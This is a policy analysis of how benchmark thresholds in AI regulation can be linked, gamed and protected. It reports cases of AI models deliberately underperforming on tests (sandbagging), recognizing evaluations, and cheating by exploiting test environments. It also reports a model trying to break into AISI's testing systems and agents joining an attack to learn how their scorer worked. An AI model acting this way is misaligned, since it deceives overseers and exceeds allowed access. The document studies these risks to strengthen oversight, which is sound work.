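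When the agency introduces a new set of tasks, it must statistically link the new version to the old one by running several reference models on both and measuring how much harder the new one is. In this simplified example, all tasks within a version are equally hard. Larkspur, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has been tested only on the old version, where the regulation's threshold is 50%.

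| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 73% | 50% |
| Reference model B | 50% | 27% |
| Reference model C | 27% | 12% |
| Larkspur | 62% | 38% (predicted) |

Each reference model's odds of success, p / (1 − p), are about 2.7 times lower on the new test. The old threshold of 50% means odds of one to one. Dividing by 2.7 gives odds of 0.37, so the new threshold should be a success rate of 27%. Larkspur would still be above it. If officials had kept the threshold at 50%, they would have ended Larkspur's duties by accident.

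The reference models should come from several companies, because models' relative strengths vary by subject. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it in software engineering, 164 to 167. If the new version of a cyber test contained more programming, a link based only on OpenAI's models could set the wrong threshold for Anthropic's.

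Test conditions must also stay the same while the agency makes the link. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the standard software and 99.9% with a specialized version. If an agency changed the tasks and the software together, it couldn't tell which change had affected the score.

An agency has to link a new version of a benchmark to the old one before the old one saturates. If every reference model scores 100% on the old version, the results don't show how much harder the new one is. The agency could avoid this by introducing each new version while several models still score between about 20% and 80% on the old one. Some designs reuse old tasks in the new version, but those tasks have had the most time to leak. Leaked answers would inflate recent models' scores on the old tasks, which would make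 the new tasks look harder than they are. The agency would then set the new threshold too low and restrict some harmless models.

A link keeps the threshold at the same level of ability, but that level may no longer pose the same danger. If the threat has changed, the agency should publicly reconsider the threshold and explain its reasons, rather than present a stricter or looser rule as a technical update.

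## How benchmark results can be gamed

Developers usually want high benchmark scores because they attract customers and investors. A legal threshold reverses this incentive for the skills it covers. If Larkspur, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, breaks into 62 of 100 test networks and duties begin above 50, its developer can avoid them by lowering the score to 50. Williams and Freund saw a similar incentive in Anthropic's old safety policy.

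Developers also have some incentive to score well, because they sell cyber capability to defenders. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, although a lower one would have required fewer safeguards. But a developer would gain most from a model that performed well for customers but poorly on the regulator's tests.

### Gaming by the developer

A developer that tests its own model decides how many attempts the model gets, how long it can work and which tools it can use. Restricting any of these can lower the score, and the developer can claim it did so to save money. Developers also weaken tests by accident. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, so an auditor who discovers weak elicitation can't assume bad faith.

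A developer can game a benchmark result through selective reporting, without changing the test. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and regulatory duties apply if it solves more than 50. A single run has about an 18% chance of ending at 50 or below. A developer that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score would have about a 64% chance of avoiding the duties. Requiring developers to register every run in advance and report them all would prevent this, provided auditors could check the computer logs.

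The developer may also choose which version to test. Companies save many checkpoints during training, and an early one may be much weaker than the model they sell, as UK AISI's tests of two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints showed. Or the developer can submit a version with its safeguards on. If Larkspur refused a third of the tasks and testers counted each refusal as a failure, its score would fall from 62 to about 41.

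The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a new model or makes a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how the company deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Extra training that made a model better at hacking but left the product otherwise the same might not require a new report. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could settle the question in the regulations that define such modifications.

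Training that lowers only the tested skill is harder to judge because it can resemble a genuine safety measure. Developers can use a method called unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which a regulator would welcome if the ability were really gone. The measure is a sham if the model fails the familiar test questions but still helps customers who ask in another way, or if a little more training restores the ability.

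Testers can look for this by comparing scores on familiar tasks with scores on new tasks that need the same skill. Leaked answers raise scores on familiar tasks, so a model that does much worse on those tasks shows the opposite pattern. But testers would need nearly 400 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. That is feasible with written questions but far from feasible with simulated networks.

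There appears to be no public case of a frontier developer deliberately lowering a dangerous-capability score. This offers little reassurance because no federal law yet gives developers a reason to do so.

### Gaming by the assessor

Using an outside assessor takes some of these choices away from the developer, but the assessor may have its own reason to be lenient, because a satisfied client is more likely to hire it again. Without falsifying anything, the assessor can choose an easy test, stop early, or accept the company's explanation of a worrying result.

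A developer can game the results by shopping for an assessor, even if all the assessors are honest. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A developer that could get private opinions from five of them would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of finding at least one that cleared the model, and could then hire that one.

The FRONTIER Act bans tying compliance auditors' pay to results, but the ban doesn't cover IVOs, whose conflicts of interest the bill leaves to later regulations. Even an assessor paid a flat fee could still worry about losing next year's contract.

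Developers can also influence what an assessor publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic proposes that evaluators protect trade secrets but otherwise generally be free to publish, even about a developer's conduct during the review.

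### Models that recognize tests

A model can distort its own score without help from its developer or assessor. To do so strategically, it must first recognize that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 413 records of evaluations and 333 records of real use. Each model answered questions about the records, such as whether somebody genuinely needed the output.

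Li and colleagues' main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. They treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. They didn't test whether the models answered honestly.

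*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only the models' internal activity could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied.

Training can make models more likely to reason about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about the set-up around a task during training meant to improve their capabilities. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, also found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

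Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of evaluation awareness, because training can change how often a model mentions a test without changing its ability to recognize one. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* shows that one training stage sharply reduced such remarks in the open OLMo 3 models and the next strongly increased them. Forkast reports that such remarks fell from 43% of samples for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI models. This drop may therefore not mean that the newer model recognizes fewer tests.

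### Deliberate underperformance

Recognizing a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and several experiments show that models can do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. O'Brien describes a similar test of o3, in which a hidden note said that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers to a chemistry test, then submitted enough wrong answers to fail.

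These experiments resemble regulation by benchmark in that a high score led to a restriction. The researchers had to tell the model the reason to underperform, but a law would make that reason public. Future models could learn from their training data that the government restricts systems that score above a threshold.

Other evidence suggests that awareness often makes little difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and other work showing that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In 2025 METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this judgment relied on an AI system's review of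 the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

Models can deliberately underperform when they have a reason to, but there is little evidence that they do so unprompted on tests of dangerous capability. A successful case would be hard to detect because it would look like a lack of ability. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are more vulnerable to gaming. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

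### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

Models can also score too high by cheating. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

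| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A law with a 24-hour threshold would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol if its cheating attempts are counted as failures, which is METR's standard treatment, but cover it if they are counted as successes or discarded. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

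UK AISI has found the same problem in cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI's staff therefore review the records by hand before publishing a capability result, which takes time that a tester with only 30 days of early access may not have.

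In a cyber test, cheating can be evidence of hacking skill. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A score of zero would not show this attempt, so a regulation could require testers to mark the task as failed and report the attempt separately.

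A benchmark's scoring system needs protection, as do its questions. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their test's scorer worked.

### Making a low score harder to fake

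Secret test items prevent a developer from training a model on the exact tasks, but the developer can still weaken the model's overall skill in the tested area beforehand. The model may also recognize an unfamiliar task as a test. Each time testers run the items on a company's servers, the items become less secret.

Testers can see what the underlying model can do if they have access to a version without refusals. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR calls "railfree". But testers need to know that this version has the same abilities as the model on sale. They can't just compare the two files, because removing refusals may change the weights. They could give both versions a large set of harmless tasks and investigate any difference in scores, but this wouldn't reveal that the test version had lost only one dangerous skill.

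It also wouldn't reveal a model that was deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine models' internals, because tests that look only at outputs are becoming less reliable. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Testers could try this on a frontier model if the developer gave them access, though a method that works on a model trained to behave this way may not work on one that learned the behaviour by itself. O'Brien proposes that CAISI work with developers on standards for making such access secure.

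A minimum elicitation standard would set the number of attempts, the token budget and the tools, and could require testers to continue until the score stopped rising. Any fixed minimum goes out of date as people find better ways to use models, and a company could meet it and do no more. The standard would be stronger if a second team tried to beat the developer's score. If Larkspur's developer reported 45 successes and outsiders got 62 from the same model, the regulator could use the higher figure and ask the company to explain the gap.

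Testing a model again after release makes it harder for a developer to submit a special version for evaluation. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers helped expose the scheme by measuring emissions on the road. AI testers could similarly test released models through ordinary customer accounts. But a released model normally has its safeguards on, and an account with the safeguards off would reveal that the user was a tester. Repeat tests also come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

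Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could also order a new assessment after a change in risk. If an IVO determined that its earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to report this within seven days.

### Assignment, penalties and whistleblowers

Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient assessor. In the example with five assessors, it would reduce the chance of wrongly clearing the dangerous model from 41% to 10%. But it would achieve little with only one or two assessors, and it might send a model with unusual biological skill to a team of cyber specialists. An agency could reduce such mismatches by drawing at random from the assessors qualified in each field.

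Paying assessors from a common fund, as Anthropic suggests, would also help. Anthropic also suggests a waiting period before former evaluators can take certain jobs, since the hope of a well-paid job at a developer could influence an assessor as much as a fee.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer also may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or give a false impression, in the report it publishes with a new model. A developer that did so would face the bill's daily fines, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent its findings either. The bill sets no specific fine for an IVO that does so, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence.

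Weak elicitation is difficult to punish under these rules. If Larkspur's developer stopped early and reported 45 successes, the number would be accurate. The government could argue that the report gave a false impression of the model's ability, but it would have to prove that the developer knew the impression was false. A requirement to report the attempts, tools and token limits would make such cases easier to prove, because leaving them out would itself be a violation.

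Often only employees would know that a company had weakened a test on purpose. Anthropic would require developers to provide anonymous internal reporting channels and would forbid both retaliation and contracts that restrict reports to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It would let members of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, but its list of incidents does not include rigged tests. Even strong whistleblower protection may not expose a model that underperforms on its own, because employees may not know about it either.

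### The secrecy trade-off

Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to train against, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks, repeating the test or challenging the result. The classified cyber benchmark under the June 2026 executive order already has this problem, though no legal duty yet depends on its results. Secrecy would also make it easier for officials to exempt a favoured company by choosing tasks its model does badly on.

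Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model, the developer could demand a hearing and see "all information on which the Secretary relied". A Secretary who relied on a classified benchmark would then have to show its tasks to the company best placed to train against them, or defend the suspension with other evidence. The bill allows a classified annex in notices to Congress but has no similar provision for the hearing. Congress could let lawyers and experts with security clearances examine the tasks for the company and forbid them to share the details with its engineers. A small developer might struggle to find such people within the 10 days it has to request a hearing.

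Outside researchers would see even less, because the bill exempts assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from public records requests, and developers may omit details from the copies they publish to protect security or trade secrets. Researchers might learn that Larkspur had passed but not what the test involved.

An agency could publish the scoring rules and test conditions while keeping the current tasks secret. It could also release tasks after replacing them. If it replaced a third of the tasks each year, outsiders could check part of the benchmark every year, and no task would need to stay secret for more than three years. But developers would learn what kind of task to expect and could train for it.

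Publishing test tasks works better for cyber than for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A cyber task becomes much less sensitive once the flaw it exploits is fixed, but a question about making a pathogen more dangerous may never be safe to publish. For weapons, a second government laboratory could repeat the tests, and judges could review the tasks in private.

Officials could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret tasks and scoring rules before each test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and altered files would produce a different code. A court could later use it to confirm that officials hadn't changed the test after seeing the score, but it would still need experts with access to the tasks to decide whether the test had been fair.
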